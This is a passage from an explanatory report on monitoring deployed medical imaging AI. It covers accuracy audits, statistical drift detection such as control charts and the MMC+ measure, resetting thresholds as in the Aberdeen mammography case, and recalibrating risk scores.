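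Aidoc reports that a 2% to 3% fall in specificity doubled or tripled the number of disagreements, an increase that staff could detect in about three weeks. A fall in sensitivity would be harder to notice because only 10.7% of the scans showed a clot. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the disagreement rate by about one percentage point.

Language models can now process a hospital's whole archive. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a system at Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, that converts written reports into structured data and flags doubtful results for review. It produced no output for 75,452 reports, and an audit would have to count such failures separately. The testers rated and corrected the system's output, so they may have overlooked some errors, as radiologists do after seeing an AI result. A hospital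 can avoid this by having staff label a few hundred of its own reports before seeing the model's answers, then comparing the two before relying on the model.

### What repeated audits have found

The Texas audit found no clear decline in sensitivity. Xi and colleagues analysed 30,348 CT scans from April 2022 to May 2025 and tested whether accuracy varied with the year, the scanner and the type of patient. They dropped the year from their final statistical model of sensitivity because it made too little difference, but kept it in the model of specificity, which was high overall. This is only moderate evidence of stability, because the software's result arrived before the radiologist began the report in 87% of cases, and growing reliance on it could have hidden a decline.

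The same audit also found problems that a hospital would have missed if it had looked only for a trend over time. Sensitivity was lower than in published studies, and it was lower in younger patients, in non-Hispanic Black patients and in outpatients at the hospital that mainly serves people with little or no insurance.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months at a large healthcare organisation in Russia and found a decline in all four. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

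| What the system predicts | AUC before use | AUC after month 6 | Calibration slope before use | Calibration slope after month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data and records | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome, from CT and MRI measurements | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

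The imaging system's AUC fell the most, while calibration worsened most in the two systems that used hospital records to predict sepsis and transfer to intensive care. In those two, the calibration slope had already dropped to about 0.87 in the first six months, when the AUC was down by only 0.01, so an audit that measured only the AUC would have found little wrong. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally, whose PPV fell as its false positives increased.

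These results don't show that a typical image-reading model will decline in the same way. Kopanitsa's imaging system predicts what will happen to a patient within 30 days from scan measurements and other clinical data, and some of those inputs went missing more often over time. A model that marks a clot on a CT scan depends on fewer inputs. An audit can also count a correct prediction as a false alarm when the warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then avoids intensive care.

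Even a well-designed audit can't measure accuracy until outcomes are known. That took 7 to 30 days for Kopanitsa's imaging system and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic system, and the hospital still had to collect enough outcomes to distinguish a real decline in accuracy from chance.

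## Detecting drift before diagnoses are confirmed

While a hospital waits for the confirmed diagnoses it needs for an audit, it can check whether the scans or the model's results have changed. These checks give an earlier warning but don't measure accuracy.

### What staff can check at once

Five signals are available as soon as the model has run:

| Signal | Changes it can catch | Changes it can miss |
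| --- | --- | --- |
| Image headers | A new scanner, a different view, older or younger patients | Anything the header fields don't record |
| Image features | Different contrast or noise, the wrong type of scan | Small signs of disease, or a new meaning for a familiar appearance |
| Distribution of scores | A shift in the model's results, even below the threshold | Changes that cancel out, such as more disease and lower sensitivity |
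| Share of scans flagged | A jump in alerts, or a model that has almost stopped marking scans | Shifts that don't cross the threshold, and most falls in sensitivity |
| Agreement with other models | Scans that the model has probably misread | Mistakes that all the models make |

Headers are the easiest to check. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues get an alert when a field contains a new value, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, or a number outside the field's previous range. The check doesn't work when the field is empty, as the contrast field often was in Essen.

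*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a monitor that uses image features, which are numbers that a neural network calculates to summarise how an image looks. The monitor detected CT images in the wrong plane, children's chest X-rays among adults', and a switch from one hospital's X-rays to another's. These are large changes, and the researchers simulated them with public datasets.

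Another approach is to train a second model to tell recent scans from old ones. If its AUC is close to 0.5, it can't tell them apart, so there is no sign of drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of an eye-disease model in which this method beat standard statistical tests but needed more training data.

### Comparing two sets of scores

Suppose the nodule model from the first worked example scored 1,000 chest CTs during the local test and another 1,000 last month:

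| Score | Local test | Last month | Local test, this score or lower | Last month, this score or lower | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 40% | 10% | 13% | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| 80% | 5% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks at the largest gap, here 10 points, and asks how often chance alone would produce one that big. With 1,000 scans in each group, a gap of more than about 6 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test reports a change. If the hospital had done only 100 scans last month, the gap would have to exceed about 14 points, and the same change would go unnoticed. With 100,000 scans in each group, a gap of 0.6 points would be enough, even though it would hardly matter to anyone. (For categories such as the make of scanner, the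 usual equivalent is the chi-square test.)

A distance measure instead gives the size of the change. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension, it is the sum of each gap multiplied by the distance to the next score: 0.10 × 9 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.02 × 40 = 3.2 percentage points. The distance doesn't keep growing as the hospital collects more scans, although it is still noisy in small samples. Staff have to decide how large a distance is worth investigating.

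Neither method identifies the cause of the change. More patients with nodules, a new scanner or a different rule for selecting scans could each have produced the figures in the table.

### A control chart for the share of scans flagged

A control chart plots one number over time, with limits that show how far it normally varies. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* notes that the method comes from industrial manufacturing, where it helps separate ordinary variation from variation with a "special cause".

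Suppose a model normally flags 10% of the 500 scans it reads each week. The standard error of the weekly share is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

With 500 scans a week and a usual flag rate of 10%, limits set at three standard errors are about 6% and 14%, so staff investigate if the model flags fewer than 30 scans in a week or more than 70. A mammography upgrade like the one that tripled a model's recall rate would set off the alarm in the first week. The chance of an alarm each week would be about 73% if the flag rate rose to 15%, but only about 8% if it rose to 12%, so the smaller rise would take around 12 weeks to detect on average. At 50 scans a week, the upper limit would be 23% and the lower one would fall below zero, so the chart could never detect a drop.

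The chart is poor at detecting missed disease. Suppose 25 of the 500 patients scanned each week have the disease, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The model now flags about 45 scans a week instead of 50, and the chance of an alarm in any week is about 1%. An audit needs only 20 confirmed cases to detect the same fall. This hospital would see that many cases in less than a week, but it would still have to wait for the diagnoses.

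False alarms add up when a hospital monitors many models. If nothing has changed, an indicator falls more than three standard errors from its expected value 0.27% of the time, by the normal approximation. Twenty models with five indicators each, checked weekly, make 5,200 checks a year, so chance alone would produce about 14 false alarms (5,200 × 0.0027). If staff instead treated every result significant at the 5% level as an alarm, they would have 260 a year, or five a week. If the indicators tend to move together, the yearly total would be about the same, but the false alarms would come in clusters.

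A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting shifts because it adds up deviations over successive scans. Luis and colleagues used one for each finding in their simulation with two chest X-ray products. They used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely a positive result was, then looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. For a finding that a product normally flags in 10% of X-rays, that means a rise to about 18% or a fall to about 5%.

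Luis and colleagues set the chance of a false alarm at about 5% for each chart, so 40 charts would produce about two false alarms by chance. At the one trust with usable data, results were stable for most findings. A separate check of image features flagged a small share of X-rays as unusual, mostly because of image-quality problems that staff could fix. The researchers didn't introduce any drift deliberately, and neither vendor updated its model during the study, so the results don't show whether the charts would catch a real decline.

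### Combining the signals into one number

Staff tracking five indicators for each of 20 models would have 100 charts to read. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combines image-file headers, image features and model scores into a single measure of how closely new X-rays match a reference set. The researchers tested it on past chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and created the drift themselves.

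First they added side-view X-rays, which the model had not learned to read. Its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. The combined measure worsened at both steps. Adding three children's X-rays for each adult one changed the measure sharply but lowered the AUC less. An alarm would still have been useful, because such models are not usually authorised for children.

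In another experiment, Soin and colleagues filled the data with patients whom the model had scored wrongly, and the measure again fell along with the AUC. This result is less impressive because they had used similarly difficult cases to set the weight of each signal. When they weighted the signals equally, the measure barely separated mild declines from severe ones.

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested MMC+, the successor to CheXstray, on data that included a real change. The data were 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, taken between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model on the first three months to detect nine findings and used the next three months as the reference. They then compared the reference with a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time until the end of the data.

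MMC+ measures how far headers, image features and scores have each moved from the reference, and scales each distance by how much it normally varies. The average of the three is close to zero when nothing has changed. Merkow and colleagues set the alarm at 10 using Cantelli's inequality, by which the chance of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is no more than 1 / (1 + k²) for any distribution. With k = 10, this upper limit is 1 / 101, or about 1%.

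There were no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a COVID-19 emergency on 10 March 2020. MMC+ began rising in mid-March and passed 10 about four weeks after the declaration. Much of the delay came from the 30-day window, which at first contained mostly older X-rays. A 15-day window would react faster but be noisier.

Merkow and colleagues also checked how often the model's AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period:

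| Finding | AUC in usual range when MMC+ was below 10 | AUC in usual range when MMC+ was 10 or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 85% | 81% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

An AUC outside the usual range sometimes meant the model had improved, as it did at detecting lung opacity from May 2020. Merkow and colleagues describe a high MMC+ as a "sensitive but not specific" sign of changed accuracy. A low MMC+ does not rule out a change, since the AUC for detecting an enlarged heart was outside its usual range in 29% of the windows with a low MMC+.

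The headers helped to explain why the model's AUC for enlarged hearts fell. The share of X-rays taken from front to back rose at about the same time, from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks bigger in this view, which makes real enlargement harder to judge.

This is good evidence that MMC+ can detect a very large change at one hospital, but it doesn't show how well MMC+ would detect a new scanner or a software update. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so hundreds of windows amount to far fewer independent tests. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft and have applied for a related patent.

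### One monitor for each site

Combining data from several places can hide a change at one of them. At Massachusetts General, the drift measure MMC+ stayed high in the emergency department after the pandemic began. In an operating room at the outpatient centre, MMC+ became less certain because the number of X-rays fell. After a subsequent 50-day gap with no data, it showed no lasting drift there.

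*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) tested separate monitors, called agents, at four simulated sites. The underlying model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour before surgery. Each agent used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare its site's latest scores with a reference. The researchers simulated the sites from four sources of research data and created drift by inserting random scores.

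| Monitoring scheme | Drift periods caught | Alarms that were correct | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor for all sites | 55% | 91% | 0.67 |
| One per site, reference from all sites | 90% | 63% | 0.72 |
| One per site, reference from that site | 86% | 75% | 0.77 |
| One per site, reference that adapts over time | 82% | 71% | 0.74 |

The F1 score combines the first two measures, with 1 as the maximum. Separate monitors caught much more of the drift, but more of their alarms were false. A small hospital would also have trouble building its own reference. The four sites had between 18 and 128 patients in the test data, so each check covered at most about 20 patients. The standard deviation of the F1 scores across simulations was 0.15 to 0.21, larger than the differences between the schemes. The study supports checking sites separately, but not a particular way of doing it.

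### Agreement with other models

A hospital can check an AI product's answers against those of other models run on the same scans, without access to the product's inner workings. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect brain bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 head CTs.

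| | Product correct | Product wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but in 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%), the other five models all made the same mistake. Most of these errors involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. A new scanner could also cause all six models to make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

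The value of a warning depends on the disease rate. If 30% of all patients had a bleed, correcting the flagged errors among scans where the product reported no bleed would have raised accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. At a rate of 5%, close to that among Stanford's outpatients, the gain was 0.41% and the false alarm rate 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists recognise and correct every flagged error.

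In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking agreement from week to week, since a sudden drop could reveal drift, but they tested agreement only on single scans. The method also requires a labelled training set for every use, and performance differed by sex, age and race. Their five brain-bleed detectors improved with more data up to roughly 10,000 labelled scans, and a typical hospital could not build five good ones.

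### Drift without lost accuracy, and the reverse

In 2024, most hospitals that monitored AI looked for changes in its accuracy, and researchers often assumed that those changes would also reveal changes in the data. Kore and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at Trillium from 2016 to 2020.

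When COVID-19 arrived in spring 2020, signs of it became common on the X-rays, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. The model's AUC, averaged over its findings, barely changed, but a drift test that combined image features and scores detected the shift after a delay. Accuracy for single findings was more sensitive to drift than the average but also much noisier. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect changes in patients or scans.

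Kore and colleagues also altered the mix of patients artificially and found that the drift test missed some changes. It detected a 5% increase in young adults, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%. It never detected an increase in male patients with samples of 500 X-rays, and with samples of 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%.

Drift can leave accuracy unchanged if the model doesn't rely on what changed, or if it still works well on the new scans. Drift had only a small effect in one case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to choose patients for nurse follow-up based on their risk of going into hospital. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one input, a blood test called LDH. Staff traced the shift to a new testing kit introduced that March, according to *A global log for medical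 AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers then simulated leaving the problem uncorrected. After 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1%, and about 1% would have had one off by more than 1%. The alarm was correct, and staff traced it to a real cause, but few patients' scores would have changed much. A similar shift in a more important input could have had a much larger effect.

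Drift and lost accuracy do sometimes occur together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its AUC fell whenever the researchers switched to a different make of X-ray machine, age group or department. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected all three changes, though it only barely detected the change of department.

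Accuracy can also fall without visible drift in the inputs, as when their relationship to outcomes changes (concept drift) or a model fails only in a small group of patients. Noori and colleagues found another hidden failure in an intensive care model in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose condition was about to worsen, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last blood test was less than 2 hours old, but 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. A check of the blood values could miss this problem because it came from the age of the results. Also tracking the time since each input was last updated would reveal it.

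Drift checks can also show when an audit sample no longer matches a hospital's patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patient mix. The audit measures 89% accuracy. If the mix changes to 90% women, true accuracy drops to 81%, but an audit with the old sample still measures 89%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that hospitals need to monitor their data even if they already measure accuracy.

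### Investigating an alarm

Kore and colleagues note that hospitals need guidance on what to do once they detect drift. The cases above suggest an order that starts with the quickest checks:

1. **Check the connection.** Staff compare the number of eligible scans with the number of results, then look for failed runs, changed routing rules and new software versions. At the Mayo Clinic, weekly runs of a prostate model dropped to zero although the right scans were still arriving. The cause was a change in the technical systems. The clinic already had an alternative model, so it retired the old one.
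2. **Consider chance.** Staff check how many scans the figure is based on and whether the next period looks the same. In Bern, the gap in AUC between men and women briefly crossed a warning limit and then shrank, probably because each 18-day period included few patients. A large jump in a model that affects urgent care shouldn't wait for a second reading.
3. **Find where and when it began.** Staff split the data by site, scanner, department and patient group, then ask radiographers, laboratory staff and engineers what changed around that date. A new testing kit or a renamed scan series is easy to confirm once someone knows to ask.
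4. **Look at the scans.** A radiologist reviews a sample from before and after the change, including scans that the model didn't mark. This can quickly reveal the wrong view, poor image quality or an obvious new type of error.
5. **Measure accuracy in the affected group.** Staff collect confirmed diagnoses for those patients first, instead of auditing everyone. If a serious error is plausible, they warn users or pause the model while they wait.
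6. **Record the outcome and update the monitor.** If accuracy has fallen, the hospital needs a remedy, such as a new threshold. If it is still acceptable, staff can make the recent scans the new reference.

The order of the last two steps matters because a hospital that resets the reference without first measuring accuracy stops the alarm but may leave the fault in place. Merkow and colleagues showed that a new reference from October to December 2020 brought MMC+ back to its normal range, although the X-ray model had not changed.

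## Resetting thresholds and recalibrating risk scores

If a model still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few of them, a hospital can often fix the problem without changing the model. The hospital can move the decision threshold or convert the scores into risks that match its own patients.

### The Aberdeen breast screening study

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 stored screens from the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. Mia gives each screen a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%.

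Yet Mia ranked the screens very well, with an AUC of 0.95. The threshold was wrong for Aberdeen's machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

Kheiron used some of Aberdeen's screens to set a local threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four machines. The image headers showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the machine's software. With the old software, Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2%, and with the new software from 23.8% to 38.6%. The first human reader's rate hardly changed. (The Royal College of Radiologists' example of a recall rate that tripled to nearly 50% appears to be this case, but it merges two findings. The upgrade caused the tripling, and the preset threshold caused the rate of nearly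 50%.)

Kheiron therefore set separate thresholds for the old software (0.2712) and the new software (0.4319). The single local threshold lay between the two, presumably because it came from a mixture of old and new images.

Setting these thresholds took a lot of data. The researchers first gave Kheiron 16,204 screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whom three years of follow-up had shown to be free of it. Too few of the cancers dated from after the upgrade, so they added 35 more. In the end, Kheiron had 118 cancers among 9,672 screens for the old software and 97 among 6,341 for the new. The researchers tested the result on the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used:

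| | Would recall | Recall rate | Cancers caught, of 303 | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% | 10.7% |

The new thresholds would have recalled about 16,000 fewer women and missed 21 more cancers. Mia would have caught 16 more cancers than the first reader and recalled 3,450 more women. It would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. Reviewers could see no cancer on the screening images of at least 17 of those 47, so a recall might not have found it.

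A recall rate of 13.0% is still above the UK limit of 9%, partly because Kheiron chose the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were as close to equal as possible. Only 0.7% of the women had cancer, so at a specificity of 87.6%, false alarms alone put the recall rate above 12%. Getting below 9% would have required a higher threshold, which would probably have missed more cancers. De Vries and colleagues suggest using Mia together with human readers. Their study was retrospective, so no woman was recalled because of Mia, and it doesn't show how readers would have responded to Mia's results.

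### Four ways to set a threshold

| Rule | What the hospital needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag a fixed share of scans | Recent scans, without diagnoses | Doesn't show how much disease the model misses |
| Catch a fixed share of cases | Confirmed positives | Can produce any number of false alarms |
| Maximise sensitivity plus specificity | Confirmed positives and negatives | The disease rate decides how much a missed case counts |
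| Weigh the harms | Calibrated scores | Staff have to agree how bad a missed case is |

The first rule is the fastest to apply. After the upgrade in Aberdeen, staff could have looked for the threshold at which the same share of women would be recalled as before. If that share is 10%, a sample of 1,000 screens is enough to set the recall rate to within about 2 percentage points. This rule assumes that the upgrade changed the scores without changing how women ranked against each other, and that cancer was as common as before.

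Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, some of them from Kheiron, propose an automatic version, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023). It matches the distribution of the new scores to that of the old ones, without needing diagnoses. If the disease has become more common, this kind of matching would hide the increase.

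*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), a study of microscope slides, used the second rule. It set the threshold to catch 90% of cases in a random sample of a hospital's slides, then tested it on the rest. The sensitivity estimate is much less precise when the sample has few positives. If a hospital has 20 positives and picks the threshold that catches 18 of them, the true sensitivity could be from 68% to 97%. With 97 positives, as many as Kheiron had for the new software, the range would be roughly 83% to 95%.

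Blum and colleagues used the third rule for their Swiss mammography machines. Because it adds sensitivity to specificity, it gives one missed case the same weight as a number of false alarms equal to (1 − disease rate) / disease rate. That is 9 false alarms at a disease rate of 10%, and would be about 149 at Aberdeen's rate. A hospital may agree with this weighting, but it should know that using the rule means accepting it.

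Under the fourth rule, the hospital decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. If that number is w, the best threshold is a risk of 1 / (1 + w). In the nodule example, a hospital that considers a missed nodule as bad as 20 false alarms would set the threshold at 1/21, or about 5%, and mark the patients with a score of 10%. If it considers a missed nodule only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and it would leave those patients unmarked. The rule only works if patients with a score of 10% really have a 10% risk.

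Many hospitals can't do any of this alone. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that hospitals can rarely reset thresholds locally. De Vries and colleagues point out that even if the vendor let hospitals adjust the threshold, many would lack the data or technical skill to do it. They suggest using national datasets to set thresholds.

### Recalibrating probabilities

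If staff act on the size of a patient's risk, moving the threshold isn't enough, and the hospital has to correct the risks themselves.

The usual methods work with log odds, also called the logit: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A risk of 50% has a logit of 0, higher risks are positive and lower ones negative. There are three main ways to turn an old risk p into a new one, p′:

| Method | Formula | When it suits |
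| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept only | logit(p′) = a + logit(p) | All the risks are too high, or all too low |
| Intercept and slope | logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p) | The risks are also too extreme, or too close together |
| Flexible curve | Any curve that rises with p | The error is confined to part of the range |

To fit the first two methods, staff use logistic regression on patients with known outcomes to find the values of a and b that best match those outcomes. Machine learning researchers call the second method Platt scaling. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets a to 0. Isotonic regression, a common flexible method, fits a step function that never decreases. The first two methods leave the AUC unchanged as long as b is positive, because the patients stay in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties between patients but never reverses their order.

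More flexible recalibration methods require data from more patients. With 1,000 patients like those in the nodule example, 100 of them with a nodule, staff can estimate the intercept precisely enough to place a predicted risk of 20% between about 16% and 25%. Estimating the slope takes more data. With 100 cases, as in the leg clot example, staff could easily mistake a correct slope of 1 for 0.8. Fitting a flexible curve takes even more data than estimating the slope. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses Platt scaling because its sepsis and delirium datasets were small.

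### When the disease rate halves

Suppose a model was well calibrated when 10% of patients had the disease, and the rate falls to 5%. Nothing else changes, so ill patients' scans look as they did before, and so do healthy patients' scans. The intercept is then the log of the new odds of disease divided by the old odds:

a = ln[(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90)] = ln(0.474) = −0.747

Every patient's odds are therefore 0.474 times what they were. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.118, a risk of 10.6% (0.118 / 1.118).

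| Old score | Correct risk now |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 65.5% |

Low risks roughly halve, but high ones fall by much less, because a scan with very strong signs of disease is still strong evidence when the disease is rarer. Halving every score would cut an 80% risk to 40%, which is too low.

If the hospital acts on risks of 20% or more, it can either recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold at 20%, or keep the old scores and raise the threshold to about 35%. Either option flags the same patients. Doing both would correct for the same change twice.

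The shortcut needs only the two disease rates, but it can be badly wrong when the patients have changed in other ways. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (2017), Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues applied a model of death after brain injury to new patients. The death rate was 34%, compared with 24% among the patients used to develop the model, yet the intercept needed almost no correction (−0.01). The new patients evidently had more of the risk factors that the model already includes.

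The opposite happened with a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless enough to leave alone. Such cancers made up 20% of cases in the original hospitals and 49% in a screening programme. An intercept calculated from these rates alone would be about 1.4, but the correct value was 2.58. A patient with a predicted 10% chance of having a harmless cancer actually had a chance of about 60%. Fitting the intercept to outcomes is safer whenever they are available.

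### Drift in hospital risk models

Calibration often gets worse while the AUC stays the same. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained models to predict kidney injury in patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, using admissions from 2003, and followed the models until 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the patients became older and took more medicines.

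Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days. All of them lost calibration, but random forests and neural networks lost less than most regression models.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, drifted much further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, EuroSCORE was predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred, so a hospital that judged its surgeons against those predictions would have rated nearly all of them excellent.

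Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals should update a model when its performance changes quickly, not only on a fixed yearly or half-yearly schedule. A later study by Davis's group followed this approach with a model that predicts kidney injury in patients having a heart catheter procedure. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. The resulting risk estimates were better calibrated than those of the original model, which overestimated risk.

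### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Refitting a whole model to local patients will always improve its fit to those patients, even if the improvement is only luck. Vergouwe and colleagues designed a closed testing procedure to guard against this. It starts with the refitted model and asks at each step whether something simpler would do about as well:

1. Is the refitted model significantly better than the original? If not, keep the original.
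2. Is it significantly better than the original with a new intercept? If not, change only the intercept.
3. Is it significantly better than the original with a new intercept and slope? If not, change those two. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

Each step uses a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better one model fits the outcomes than another, allowing for the number of values estimated in each. If the original model is correct, the procedure selects an unnecessary change about 5% of the time, and up to 8% in small samples.

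| Model | Had the outcome | Chosen update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless prostate cancer | 136 of 278 | New intercept |
| Death after brain injury | 281 of 822 | Refit |
| Serious infection in children with fever | 223 of 2,019 | Refit |

In the prostate example, a refitted model was far better than the original, so a researcher who compared only those two would have adopted it. But changing only the original model's intercept worked about as well, and the refitted model's predictions would have been too extreme in new patients, with a calibration slope of 0.86. In the fever example, the improvement from refitting was statistically significant, but the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. With 2,019 children, the test can detect differences too small to matter.

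A hospital usually can't refit a commercial product, but it can still compare four simpler options that need only scores and outcomes: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a flexible curve. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used a related test to choose among these options in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

The closed procedure can also fail when data are scarce. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, simulated updating a model of death in the year after a lung transplant. They updated it every three months from 2010 to 2015, each time using only the latest three months of transplants, which included about 60 deaths. They then tested it on the next three months' patients:

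| Update every three months | Values estimated each time | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 7 on average | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Recalibration brought the average risk closer to the observed death rate, which had fallen since the model's development, and it gave the best overall accuracy. Refitting 15 values to 60 deaths made the individual predictions almost meaningless. Closed testing chose a refit in 5 of its 12 updates, so it had much of the same problem. With six months between updates, and so about 120 deaths for each, the calibration slope for closed testing recovered to 0.75.

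A new intercept is therefore a sensible first choice for a hospital with few cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* also found that, for COVID-19 patients, correcting only the intercept worked almost as well as correcting the slope too. *Learning from drops* (2026) recommends these modest corrections when the model still ranks patients well, and refitting when the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed substantially.

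### Recent tests on imaging models

Aberdeen was a favourable case because the model's ranking was excellent. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested the same remedy on models with a much poorer ranking. They trained 45 networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. Each network was trained on one of three public datasets. The average AUC was 0.91 on images from that dataset, but 0.70 on images from the other two.

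The researchers then reset each threshold using 10% of the new images, between 48 and 70 of them, and tested it on the rest. The table compares the results with Aberdeen's:

| | Sensitivity before and after | Specificity before and after | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aberdeen, AUC 0.95 | 98% to 91% | 52% to 88% | 75% to 90% |
| Glaucoma, AUC 0.70 | 73% to 61% | 51% to 67% | 62% to 64% |

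In Aberdeen, a small loss of sensitivity brought a large gain in specificity. For the glaucoma networks, the loss was almost as large as the gain, and the improvement in the average could be due to chance. Using 30% of the new images instead of 10% raised the average by less than one point, so the networks' ranking of the images limited the improvement, not the sample size.

On a fourth dataset the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, and a new threshold made no difference. Networks trained on that dataset did little better on its own images, so its labels may be unreliable. All the datasets were small, and these were research models, so the exact figures don't carry over to commercial products. But the comparison is a reason for a hospital to check the local AUC before spending months collecting cases for a new threshold. Rahman and colleagues got a better ranking, with an AUC of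 about 0.755, only when they retrained the networks with standardised or more widely varied colours.

A developer can't recalibrate a model for a hospital in advance. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested two chest X-ray models, trained on the public collection CheXpert, on another public collection, MIMIC-CXR. Calibrating the models on CheXpert with temperature scaling barely changed their overall calibration error on MIMIC-CXR, but it made both models more confident in their wrong answers for both findings tested. The study covers only one pair of collections and one calibration method.

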